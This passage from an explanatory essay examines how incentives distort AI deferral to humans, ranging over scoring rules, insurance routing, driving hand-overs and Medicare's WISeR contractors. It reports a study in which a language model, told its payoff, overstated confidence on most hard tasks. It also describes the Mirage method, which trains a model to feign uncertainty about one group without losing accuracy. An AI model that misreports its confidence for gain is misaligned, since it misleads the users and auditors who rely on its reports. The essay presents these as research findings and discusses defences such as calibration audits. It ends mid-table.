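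A public test can't set a penalty for wrong answers that suits every buyer, which is one reason Kalai and colleagues want the confidence target written into the instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one each do best under some penalties and worse under others. If the instructions state the target, a single model could do well under every penalty by answering more or less often as the target changes. The researchers also want existing tests to adopt the penalty, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence alongside the many that reward guessing.

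Changing the tests would remove only some of the pressure to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, can similarly favour confident and wordy replies over accurate ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats the grading explanation as one of three, alongside a proof that no language model can be right about everything and training on the ratings of people who prefer answers that agree with them.

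A model that always answers can still be useful in a routing system if it gives a reliable confidence score, but training may damage the score too. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, and less so afterwards. GPT-4 is an old model, so the chart is only a reason to check newer ones. A buyer should test the calibration of the exact version it will use.

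### Rewarding honest confidence

A test can score the confidence figure itself. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives it an average score of 0.24, while stating 90% gives it 0.33. Stating the true chance always gives the best average, and a score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

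This works only if nothing else depends on the stated confidence. In a routing system, a stated confidence of 90% might let the model keep a claim that would go to the clerk at 60%. If keeping the claim is worth more to the maker than the 0.09 points lost by exaggerating, the maker gains by overstating the model's confidence.

### A game in which honesty fails

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. In the paper's proportions, a finished task is worth $100 to the user. Doing it herself always works but takes $50 worth of effort, while the agent charges $10. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones.

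The user gains $75 on average by delegating an easy task, compared with $50 by doing it herself. She gains only $5 by delegating a hard one. She should therefore delegate whenever the chance of success is above 60%. But only the agent knows which kind of task it has, and it reports either high or low confidence.

Some agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most in fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know which type she is dealing with, and she learns how a task would have turned out only if she delegates it.

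If she believed that every agent reported honestly, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, because even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee, fail, and look as honest as before. It would start exaggerating, so her belief would be wrong. Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

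How much a strategic agent exaggerates depends on how much trust it could lose. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it exaggerates on every hard task. If a single failure would end the user's trust, exaggerating earns this round's fee but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent then exaggerates on every hard task only if it values this round's fee at more than 85% of the next one. Otherwise, it exaggerates on some hard tasks and reports its uncertainty on the others.

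Strategic agents under-report, claiming low confidence on an easy task, only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. Whenever they do, they also exaggerate. They report every easy task as hard and some hard tasks as easy, until a low report is at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. The user then has no reason to prefer agents that sound confident.

### A language model plays the game

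The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of the easy tasks. Under four other wordings of the instructions, the rate of exaggeration ranged from 62% to 86%.

The harm to the user depends on the share of tasks that are hard. Each easy task she delegates leaves her $25 better off than doing it herself, and each hard one leaves her $45 worse off. If 80% of tasks are easy, an honest agent gains her an average of $20 per task, and exaggeration on 56% of the hard ones reduces that gain by about $5. If only 20% are easy, an honest agent gains her $5 per task, but the exaggeration costs her about $20, so she would be better off without the agent.

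Arghal and colleagues calculated that, across all the situations they tested, the model's reports eliminated 68% of the gains that an honest agent would have brought to a trusting user. A user who knew exactly how often the model exaggerated would still suffer about 71% of that loss, because she could no longer tell from a high report whether the task was easy or hard.

In a second test, the model had to judge its chances on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question once normally and once as an agent in the game.

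| | Ordinary question | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

If an organisation automated every answer with a confidence of at least 90%, the game's incentives would raise its error rate from 13% to 26%. Part of the increase came from the fall in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. They tried shortening the prompt, allowing longer answers and removing the instruction to reason about the game, but accuracy still fell each time.

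These results show that a language model can exaggerate to gain a reward when somebody explains the reward to it, but not how often models in real use do this. The researchers told the model to maximise its payoff, called the model "STRATEGIC" and explained that its report need not match the truth. They tested only one model, used a formula in place of a human user and assumed how the second round would go.

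A claims model normally has no information about its maker's fees, but those fees can still discourage honest scores. The maker earns the fees and controls the scores by deciding how to train the model and which version to release. To test whether real contracts have this effect, researchers could compare the same product's calibration under different payment terms.

An insurer can protect itself better than the user in the game can. The user sees the results of at most two tasks, so a failure can always pass for bad luck. An insurer might have thousands of claims with a score of 90%, and if 260 in every thousand are wrong, luck is not a plausible explanation. But the insurer will find this out only if it checks a random sample of its automated claims.

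### Making a model falsely unsure

An organisation can also gain from a model whose confidence is too low. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without being seen to refuse them. Its model marks them as uncertain, and the lender puts them through a slow, demanding review until many give up. The lender's records show few refusals, and deferring uncertain cases looks like responsible caution.

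The researchers built such a model with a training method they call Mirage. The model learns in the usual way for most people, but for the chosen group it learns to give the right answer only slightly more weight than the wrong one. In one test, the model used loan records to predict whether borrowers would repay. The chosen group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the records. For this group, the target was 60% for the right answer and 40% for the wrong one.

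The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after it. An inspector who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though the lender could now set a threshold that sent most of the group to manual review. The method also worked in other tests. In one, a model that estimated age from photographs became less confident only about the faces of white men.

Rabanser and colleagues propose checking calibration instead. An auditor sorts cases with known answers into bands by the model's confidence score, then compares the average score in each band with the share of answers the model got right. If the model has been trained to doubt a group of people, its scores for them will be around 60%, but its predictions will be right far more often than that. In the loan test, the average calibration error over all the records rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points,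 but it was about 11 points in the band that contained the targeted group. An auditor should therefore check each band as well as the average.

The company may want to keep its model secret, and the auditor can't trust scores that the company hands over. The proposed check therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret information without revealing the information. The company commits to a particular model. It then proves that this model produced the scores and that the error in every band is below an agreed limit, while the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

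For the small loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per record, so checking 1,000 records would take about seven minutes. For the large image model, the estimated time was 333 seconds per photograph, or nearly four days for 1,000 photographs.

The check can miss a group that is absent or rare in the auditor's data, and a lender that knows what the data contain could target such a group. Models often become miscalibrated by accident, so failing the check doesn't prove bad intent. A lender with a well-calibrated model could pass and still treat applicants unfairly by making manual review needlessly slow for the people it defers. An auditor should also compare how long each group waits and how many applicants give up.

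The paper shows that this kind of abuse is possible, not that any lender has tried it. It also cites research on a similar attack by outsiders, who tamper with a model's training data so that it defers far more cases than the staff can handle.

### Fees for each automated case

Suppose the maker of the insurer's model charges $2 for every claim that the model closes without a person. The maker earns $1,800 if the hard claims go to the clerk and $2,000 if the model keeps them. Keeping them costs the insurer $1,500 more in errors than it saves on reviews, and the insurer also pays the extra $200 in fees. The maker therefore has a reason to discourage deferral even when doing so costs the insurer far more than the maker gains. It could recommend a lower threshold, or choose the version of the model that tends to give higher scores, without falsifying anything.

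The insurer could instead make the maker share the cost of mistakes. If the maker pays back $8 for every wrong automated claim, its average income from a claim is:

$2 − $8 × chance that the model is wrong

This is positive only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right, which is the correct threshold for the hard claims. The maker would lose an average of $1.20 on each hard claim the model kept, so it would want the clerk to decide them. The contract works like the test with a penalty of 3, because the maker earns $2 for a right decision and loses $6 for a wrong one. The repayment should be higher on claims where the clerk is more accurate than on the hard ones, and for the middling claims it would be $10.

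These sums are correct if the insurer discovers every error. If it finds only a quarter of them, it must charge the maker $32 for each one it finds to keep the incentive the same. As with penalties for clerks, the charge must apply to both kinds of error. Otherwise, the maker can pay less by making the model refuse more claims.

A maker paid a flat yearly fee gains nothing by keeping a claim from the clerk, but it also has little immediate reason to reduce errors. The US Medicare pilot's method of paying contractors raises a related problem.

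A company that builds its own model can create the same incentive without a contract, for example by giving managers a bonus for automating more claims. Lemonade and Allianz both publish the share of claims they automate. That figure is their coverage, and it doesn't show how many automated decisions were right.

### Handing over too late

Blame can affect when a system hands control to a person, as well as how often. Many cars can now steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Suppose the maker gets the blame for any crash while the system is in control, and the driver for any crash after she takes over. The maker then benefits if the system gives up control just before a crash it can't avoid.

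A driving system might meet 100 difficult situations on the road, 90 of which it could handle by itself. If it hands over to the driver ten seconds ahead in all 100, she might avoid a crash in 99. If it waits until the last second, it handles the 90 and passes her the other ten, and she might avoid a crash in only two of those. The late hand-over leads to eight crashes instead of one. But the maker gets no blame under either policy, and the system that hands over late may even look like the better product, because it interrupts the driver ten times instead of 100.

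US crash-reporting rules make this harder to hide. Since June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has required the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement even if the car rejected it.

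A system that hands control to the driver one second or 20 seconds before impact therefore still counts as engaged. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so a hand-over early enough to avoid being counted would usually give the driver time to take control.

The order covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control the car's speed but require the driver to pay attention throughout, and automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions. Manufacturers must report a Level 2 crash within five days of learning about it if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle involved hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Makers and operators of automated driving systems must also report crashes that lead to a tow and many that cause only minor damage. The duties are lighter for a system that leaves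 a human formally in charge, which gives a company some reason to keep its product in that category.

A notice from NHTSA (2021) already describes the 30-second window. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice published in May, the agency decided to keep it. The agency wanted to allow for the time a hand-over takes and for "potential mode confusion", when a driver is unsure whether she or the car is in control. It added that a very different window might make new reports hard to compare with older ones. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The 2026 notice gives no evidence that manufacturers time hand-overs to avoid blame, so the case for the window doesn't depend on anyone having done so.

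The order sets which crashes a company must report, not who is legally responsible for them. A court could still blame the driver for a crash that happened one second after she took over. The reports also include crashes in which the system did nothing wrong, such as when a driver switches it off and runs a red light 20 seconds later. NHTSA expects about 3,704 reports of Level 2 crashes a year and uses them to choose which crashes to investigate. It warns against using them to compare technologies, partly because it doesn't collect the distance each company's cars have driven.

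An insurer could apply the same idea to claims. Suppose it must answer every claim within ten days, and the model passes a difficult one to the clerk only on the ninth. If the insurer records only the final decision-maker, any mistake she makes in the rush will count against her alone. The insurer could also count the mistake against the model whenever the hand-over came in the last three days, so that the maker gains nothing by having the model hold a claim until it is too late for her to check it.

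## What happens when only a person may refuse?

One-sided rules exist mainly to protect customers from wrong refusals. A customer may never contest a wrong refusal because she doesn't know the policy well enough to spot the error, or is too ill to argue. A clerk who is about to refuse a claim can phone her about a missing receipt, and can explain the decision afterwards.

Requiring a clerk to make every refusal protects the customer only if the clerk really considers the claim. The rule makes refusals more expensive than approvals, so an organisation can save money by approving more claims automatically or by spending less time on each refusal.

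### Approving too easily and refusing too quickly

Suppose the pet insurer receives an $8 claim, and a clerk's review costs $10. Even if the claim is certainly false, paying it costs less than having the clerk refuse it. The insurer would do best to let the model pay every claim under $10. Honest customers would get their money at once, but a dishonest one who discovered the limit could send in many false $8 claims. The insurer would need to review a random sample of small claims, or those from customers who file many of them.

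The opposite problem arises with claims the insurer would like to refuse. If the clerk's $10 review takes ten minutes, a refusal she makes in 1.2 seconds costs two cents at the same rate, and the file still shows that a person made it. The insurer also keeps the money it would have paid out, so it has little reason to object if she refuses claims carelessly.

Which problem is worse depends largely on who gains from a refusal. Canada's immigration department saves no payout when it refuses to extend a visitor's stay, so a one-sided rule appeals mainly because it gets through applications faster. A company that pays claims out of its own funds may be tempted to save both time and money, and end up paying small claims and refusing large ones without reading them.

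### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. European data protection regulators responded with guidance that token involvement doesn't count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored her. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew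 strongly on it. So having a bank employee sign the refusal doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in credit scoring, public benefits and immigration. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override them and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for these kinds of systems, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

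Since January 2025, California law has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change a patient's care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Health insurers may still let software approve care.

### Does a duty to involve a person help?

Ben Green examined 41 policies of this general kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking that the policies require. The evidence from bail judges and Anthropic's paid testers supports this claim. The judges usually made decisions worse when they overrode an algorithm, and the testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

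Green's more serious charge was that oversight duties can legitimise flawed systems. An agency might find it hard to defend an unreliable algorithm that acted alone, but it can adopt the same algorithm by promising that an official will check each decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the algorithm's maker can blame the official. Green wanted agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. He also wanted the public to have a say before the agency went ahead.

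Defenders of oversight duties reply that these duties make someone accountable, even if they do little for accuracy. A doctor who signs a refusal can lose her licence, a court can ask for her reasons, and the patient has somebody to argue with. None of this is possible with software alone. But accountability requires records of what the doctor did, such as which documents she opened and for how long. Without them, she takes the blame because she signed, and nobody can tell whether she had a fair chance to decide. A law could answer much of Green's objection by requiring those records along with the signature, and by making organisations test whether their reviewers catch mistakes.

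### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A 2023 ProPublica investigation showed how little checking a person can do before refusing a claim. The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check the test or treatment on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which the company would cover it. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could refuse them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

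That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes per claim, the same refusals would have taken 50,000 hours.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster for routine services, and that no patient went without care because of it, since the review came after treatment. This is partly fair. If a claim fails only because two codes don't match, a doctor may have little to examine, and calling the refusal automatic would be more honest. But the patient may then have to pay for treatment she has already had. ProPublica also found an internal document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal, so most mistakes would probably have stood.

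### How the Medicare pilot works

In a Medicare pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), the companies that handle refusals earn money from them. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that it began requiring prior authorization in January 2026 for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot should run until the end of 2031.

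The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, chose services it considers prone to fraud or waste. They include steroid injections into the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some pilot states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. The pilot leaves out emergencies and does not change what Medicare covers.

A technology company handles the requests in each state. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The company normally has three days to decide, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient.

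A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and can ask to discuss it with another clinician. She can also treat the patient without making a request and send Medicare the claim. A clinician working for the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, whether it is then approved or refused, so the one-sided rule applies only to requests made in advance.

Doctors and patients can appeal only against a denied claim, and there is no claim until somebody has provided the treatment. If a request is refused, the doctor must warn the patient before treatment that Medicare may not cover it. A patient who can't risk the bill then has nothing to appeal against if the doctor stops resubmitting the request.

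### How CMS pays the contractors

The companies receive a share of the money that their refusals save. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the calculation for a refused request, which in outline is:

payment = regional benchmark × discount × payment rate × quality adjustment

The regional benchmark is Medicare's average spending on the service in that area. CMS discounts it, applies the contractor's payment rate, and then adjusts the result for how accurate and punctual the contractor has been. For a claim refused after treatment, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid. A contractor therefore earns the same for refusing a cheap version of a service in advance as for refusing an expensive one, but it earns more for refusing a larger claim after treatment.

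The contractor earns nothing for approving a request. By contrast, the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

CMS argues that several safeguards discourage wrong refusals:

- It pays only once per patient for each service, however many times the contractor refuses the request.
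- The contractor bears the cost of handling every resubmission.
- The contractor loses the payment if it approves the request on resubmission or if somebody wins an appeal.
- CMS audits decisions, and poor accuracy or lateness lowers the quality adjustment.
- It can withhold payment from a contractor that performs badly, or remove it from the pilot.

### What a wrong refusal earns

CMS's explanation of the formula gives no percentages, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose a contractor would earn $500 for refusing a $5,000 treatment. A clinician's review of the refusal costs $50, and looking at the case again after a successful challenge costs another $50. An approval is automatic and costs nothing. If the treatment meets Medicare's criteria and the contractor refuses it anyway, its average gain is:

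$500 × (1 − chance of reversal) − $50 − $50 × chance of reversal

| Share of wrong refusals reversed | Contractor's average gain from a wrong refusal | Extra fine per reversal that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $450 | No fine would be enough |
| 5% | $422.50 | $8,450 |
| 25% | $312.50 | $1,250 |
| 50% | $175 | $350 |
| 75% | $37.50 | $50 |
| 90% | −$45 | None needed |

The contractor gains from wrong refusals unless about 82% of them are reversed. Losing the fee on appeal is a weak deterrent because it only takes back money the contractor should never have earned. If patients challenged refusals as rarely as Cigna expected its customers to, a wrong refusal would be worth more than $420 to the contractor, even if every challenge succeeded.

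The single payment stops a contractor from collecting several fees by refusing the same patient repeatedly, but the contractor still earns the first fee. Each resubmission it has to review reduces its profit from refusing. At $50 a review, it would use up its $500 fee after refusing the original request and nine resubmissions, but few doctors are likely to resubmit that many times.

This contractor would earn the most in fees by refusing every request, valid or not, at any of the reversal rates up to 75%. The audits, the risk of losing the contract, and the consciences of the clinicians who sign the refusals must be holding it back.

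The quality adjustment could be a strong deterrent because it applies to all of a contractor's fees. Suppose a contractor earns $1 million by correctly refusing 2,000 requests, and wrongly refuses another 200. If a quarter of the wrong refusals were reversed, the 200 together would still add $62,500 to its profit. A cut of about 6% in all its fees would cancel that gain. But if auditors had only a one-in-four chance of finding the wrong refusals, the cut would have to be about 23%. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends on how many refusals CMS audits and how large the cuts are.

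The clinician who must review each refusal could stop the wrong ones, but she works for the contractor. If a quarter of wrong refusals would otherwise be reversed, each one she catches costs her employer about $360 in expected income. More careful review also takes longer, which costs more in wages. The contractor therefore has a financial reason to give her little time, and any reviewer's attention fades anyway. CMS could change this incentive by employing the clinicians itself, or by paying contractors the same fee for a correct approval as for a correct refusal.

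Medicare has its own reason to want someone to refuse treatments, because it pays doctors for each service and so rewards them for ordering more. Yaver (2026), a critic of the pilot, acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*. When CMS invited companies to apply, it cited an estimate that about a quarter of US health spending is waste. But paying a company to refuse treatment doesn't cancel out the bias of a doctor paid to provide it. Opposing interests can produce good decisions in a courtroom because a judge hears both sides. The closest equivalent in WISeR is the appeal, which isn't available to a patient who never gets the treatment.

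### The first months

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority for certain Medicare reimbursement claims" to the companies, as Hanson reports. It also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect.

By then, CMS had warned four of the six contractors. Its warning letters date from January to March and became public in October, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records.

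| Contractor | What CMS wrote | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said it was meeting its deadlines by February 28 |
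| Virtix Health (Washington) | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its "denial patterns" raised questions | No written reply in the released records |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal had missed both the original deadline and a one-month extension | No written reply in the released records |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. Zyter said that its problems had not affected the clinical reviews.

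EFF had already released about 1,000 pages of contracts, status reports and complaints in September. Cohen (2026), writing for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials, "operational chaos" and reports of harm to patients. EFF is a party to the lawsuit and a critic of the pilot, and a doctor's complaint doesn't establish that a refusal was wrong.

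The most detailed figures on delays come from Washington state, where the hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April. The hospitals said that patients were waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. The hospitals had also hired staff for the paperwork. They earn money from these procedures, so they aren't neutral, but the delays they describe are far longer than the three days that contractors have to decide.

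Delay can be a burden even when the patient gets the treatment, and such cases would not show up in a count of refusals. Tahir describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February, he arrived to find that he needed approval first. He went back for the injection about a month later, so he spent ten hours on the road in all.

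### Did the payment formula cause the problems?

CMS's letters cover only the first three months, and they don't show that any patient lost care she needed. Most of the failings they describe look more like the result of a rushed start than an attempt to earn fees, because a contractor gains nothing from a portal that doesn't open and isn't paid for undecided requests.

The letter to Virtix is the most relevant to the worry about pay, because in it CMS questioned the company's pattern of refusals. But CMS was asking whether Virtix had followed the pilot's guidance. Virtix might have misread the criteria, or refused requests because documents were missing, without considering its fee.

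Blank and missing letters could still make the incentive worse. A doctor who doesn't know why the contractor refused a request can't easily correct it, so fewer wrong refusals will be reversed. If reversals fell from 50% to 25% in the example above, the contractor would gain $312.50 from each wrong refusal instead of $175. It would therefore profit from sending blank letters or none at all, unless CMS penalised it for doing so.

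Each contractor's approval and refusal rates also wouldn't show whether it was refusing the right requests. Contractors in states with more fraud ought to refuse more requests, and some states include skin substitutes while others don't. A refusal rate of 30% could mean good detection in one state and too many wrong refusals in another. Even the share of refusals reversed is hard to interpret, because it depends on how persistently doctors contest refusals and on how often the contractor is wrong.

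A better test would be for independent clinicians to review a random sample of each contractor's approvals and refusals without seeing the original decisions. If contractors wrongly refused care much more often than they wrongly approved it, CMS would have good reason to suspect the payment formula. It could also pay some contractors per review, as it does its regional contractors, and compare their errors with those of contractors paid from savings. Its audits may already contain some of the data needed. In June, Democrats in Congress pressed the agency to release more (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

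### The pilot's future

Opposition in Congress has sometimes crossed party lines. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to end the pilot, with the parties on opposite sides (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Congress then passed a stopgap spending law that left WISeR running until at least December 11, 2026.

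Three days before that deadline, House leaders proposed another stopgap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would move the deadline to March 19, 2027. It would provide full-year funding only for the legislative branch and for military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). Congress would put off the health department's annual budget, the natural place for a ban on WISeR.

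The package also contains changes to Medicare. *Year-end health deal's winners and losers* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) lists doctors and testing laboratories among those likely to gain and does not mention WISeR. Bettelheim and Owens warned on December 8 that the deal could still fall apart or shrink. If Congress passes the extension without a clause on WISeR, the pilot can continue into the spring with the same payment formula. Democrats, who led the Senate attempt to end the pilot, take control of both chambers on January 3.

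## Does a rule that works at first keep working?

The insurer's cheapest rule sends the clerk the 100 hard claims in every 1,000 and lets the model decide the other 900. The model gets 57 of those 900 wrong, but the insurer will hear about far fewer. Suppose half the errors are wrong payments, which no customer reports, and customers contest one in five of the wrong refusals. The insurer then learns of about six errors, and the model appears more than 99% accurate on these claims, when its actual accuracy is 93.7%.

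The rule also makes it hard to compare the clerk with the model. The clerk doesn't read the automated claims, so nobody knows how well she would have decided them. The model's performance on the claims routed to her is also unknown unless the software stores the answers the model would have given.

The rule can therefore fail without anyone noticing. If the model's accuracy on middling claims fell from 85% to 75%, it would make 30 more errors per 1,000 claims, which would cost $3,000, twice what the rule saves compared with using the model alone. The insurer would still automate 90% of claims, and customers would still get fast answers.

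### Supervisors who never find out

Even a person who supervises every decision may not learn whether the machine is better than she is. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model this problem mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* In their model, a doctor has her own opinion about each patient and sees the machine's prediction, then decides whether to do a biopsy. She learns the correct diagnosis and revises her opinion of the machine only if she does the biopsy, which they call verification bias.

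For example, suppose one patient in 100 has cancer and the machine is one of two kinds. The better kind flags 90% of cancers and 5% of healthy patients, while the worse kind flags 80% of cancers and 10% of healthy patients. The doctor's accuracy is between the two.

While she trusts the machine, she does a biopsy on every patient it flags. If it is the better kind, she finds nine cancers and about 50 false alarms among 1,000 patients. Each cancer raises the odds that the machine is the better kind by an eighth, but each false alarm halves them, so she soon stops trusting it. The roughly 940 healthy patients it didn't flag are also evidence in its favour, but she draws no conclusion from them because she never did biopsies on them.

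Once she distrusts the machine, she does biopsies on patients she herself suspects, including some the machine cleared. Most of these patients turn out to be healthy, so her trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that the cycle never ends if the machine is better than she is and few enough cases need action, which with these numbers means fewer than about 25%. If the machine is worse and more than about 42% of cases here need action, she may become permanently convinced that it is better.

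ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* points out that a doctor who overrules a good machine may therefore have no particular dislike of machines. An insurer that investigates only the claims its model flags has the same problem. It finds out which flagged claims were honest, but not which of the claims it paid without investigation were fraudulent.

### What an organisation can learn from its records

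*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) sets out what an organisation can learn about the effect of deferral from different kinds of records. If it has both the model's and the person's answers on the cases routed to a person, it can compare them directly. On the hard claims, the clerk gets 85% right and the model would have got 60%, so deferral raises accuracy by 25 percentage points. Since only a tenth of claims are hard, overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points.

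The researchers tested seven deferral systems on five datasets. On chest X-rays, deferring a fifth of cases raised accuracy on the deferred scans of male patients by about 26 points. The gain for female patients was smaller and could have been due to chance. On galaxy photographs, deferring 10% or 20% of cases raised measured accuracy overall, but the gains on the deferred photographs were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed both problems.

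Often only one party's answer exists for a given case. If a hospital lets a model diagnose some patients and sends the rest to doctors, nobody knows what the doctors would have said about the first group. The system's owner may also refuse to show an outside auditor the model's answers on cases deferred to people. The organisation can then compare cases just on either side of the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity.

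Suppose the insurer's threshold is 90%. Claims that score 89.9% go to the clerk and claims that score 90.1% stay with the model, but the two groups are almost alike. If the clerk gets 96% of her group right and the model gets 90% of its group right, the 6-point difference is probably due to who decided the claims. A review must improve accuracy by more than 10 points to pay for itself, so the insurer should lower the threshold and let the model keep more claims.

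This comparison doesn't apply to claims that score 60% or 99%. It needs many cases near the threshold, and most of the researchers' estimates on real datasets could have been due to chance. It also assumes that each party's accuracy changes smoothly around the threshold, which researchers can disprove with data but can't confirm.

Both methods require the right answer to each case, which insurers often don't have, although research datasets do include it. They also assume that who handles one case doesn't affect the others. If the clerk gets worse at hard claims because the easy ones now go to the model, the insurer can use its records to compare her with the model now, but not to measure how much accuracy she has lost because of the rule.

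### When records favour the machine

Information that people use but don't record can make a machine look better than it is. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives an abstract example that could describe a hospital with two treatments. Half the patients gain two units of health from treatment A and nothing from B. The other half gain one unit from B and nothing from A. A doctor who talks to the patients picks the right treatment 80% of the time, but the records don't show which group each patient was in.

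The doctor's patients gain 1.2 units on average. If a machine gave everyone treatment A, the average gain would be only 1.0. But in the records, patients who received A gained 1.6 on average, because the doctor mostly gave it to those it suited. A designer who used that figure to predict the machine's results would replace the doctor and make the patients worse off.

Gao and Yin propose assuming a limit on how strongly unrecorded information could have affected the doctor's choices and judging the machine by the worst case within that limit. If the information could change the odds of choosing a treatment by up to a factor of four, the worst case for giving everyone A is a gain of 1.0, so the hospital should keep the doctor. The limit is hard to choose. The hospital may still pick a bad machine if the limit is too low, or reject a good one if the limit is too high.

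The insurer faces this problem again whenever it retrains its model on the clerk's decisions. If she pays most claims of a certain kind after calling the vet, the model may learn to pay all claims of that kind without a call.

### Do people lose their skill?

The clerk's skill may also change because the machine does some of her work. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a worker who takes over when a machine fails. Here h is the share of the work that goes through her, π is the machine's error rate, φ is how fast she learns and γ is how fast she forgets. Her skill stays level when learning balances forgetting:

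φ × π × h = γ × (1 − h)

The left side includes π because the model assumes that she learns from the machine's failures, when she has to do the work herself. The right side is what she forgets because the machine does the remaining share. Solving for h gives the share of the work she must do to keep her skill:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

The table uses φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.01. Its last column uses an extension of the formula from *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) and assumes that checking a correct answer teaches a tenth as much as dealing with a failure.

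| Machine's error rate | Share needed if only failures teach | Share needed if correct answers teach a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
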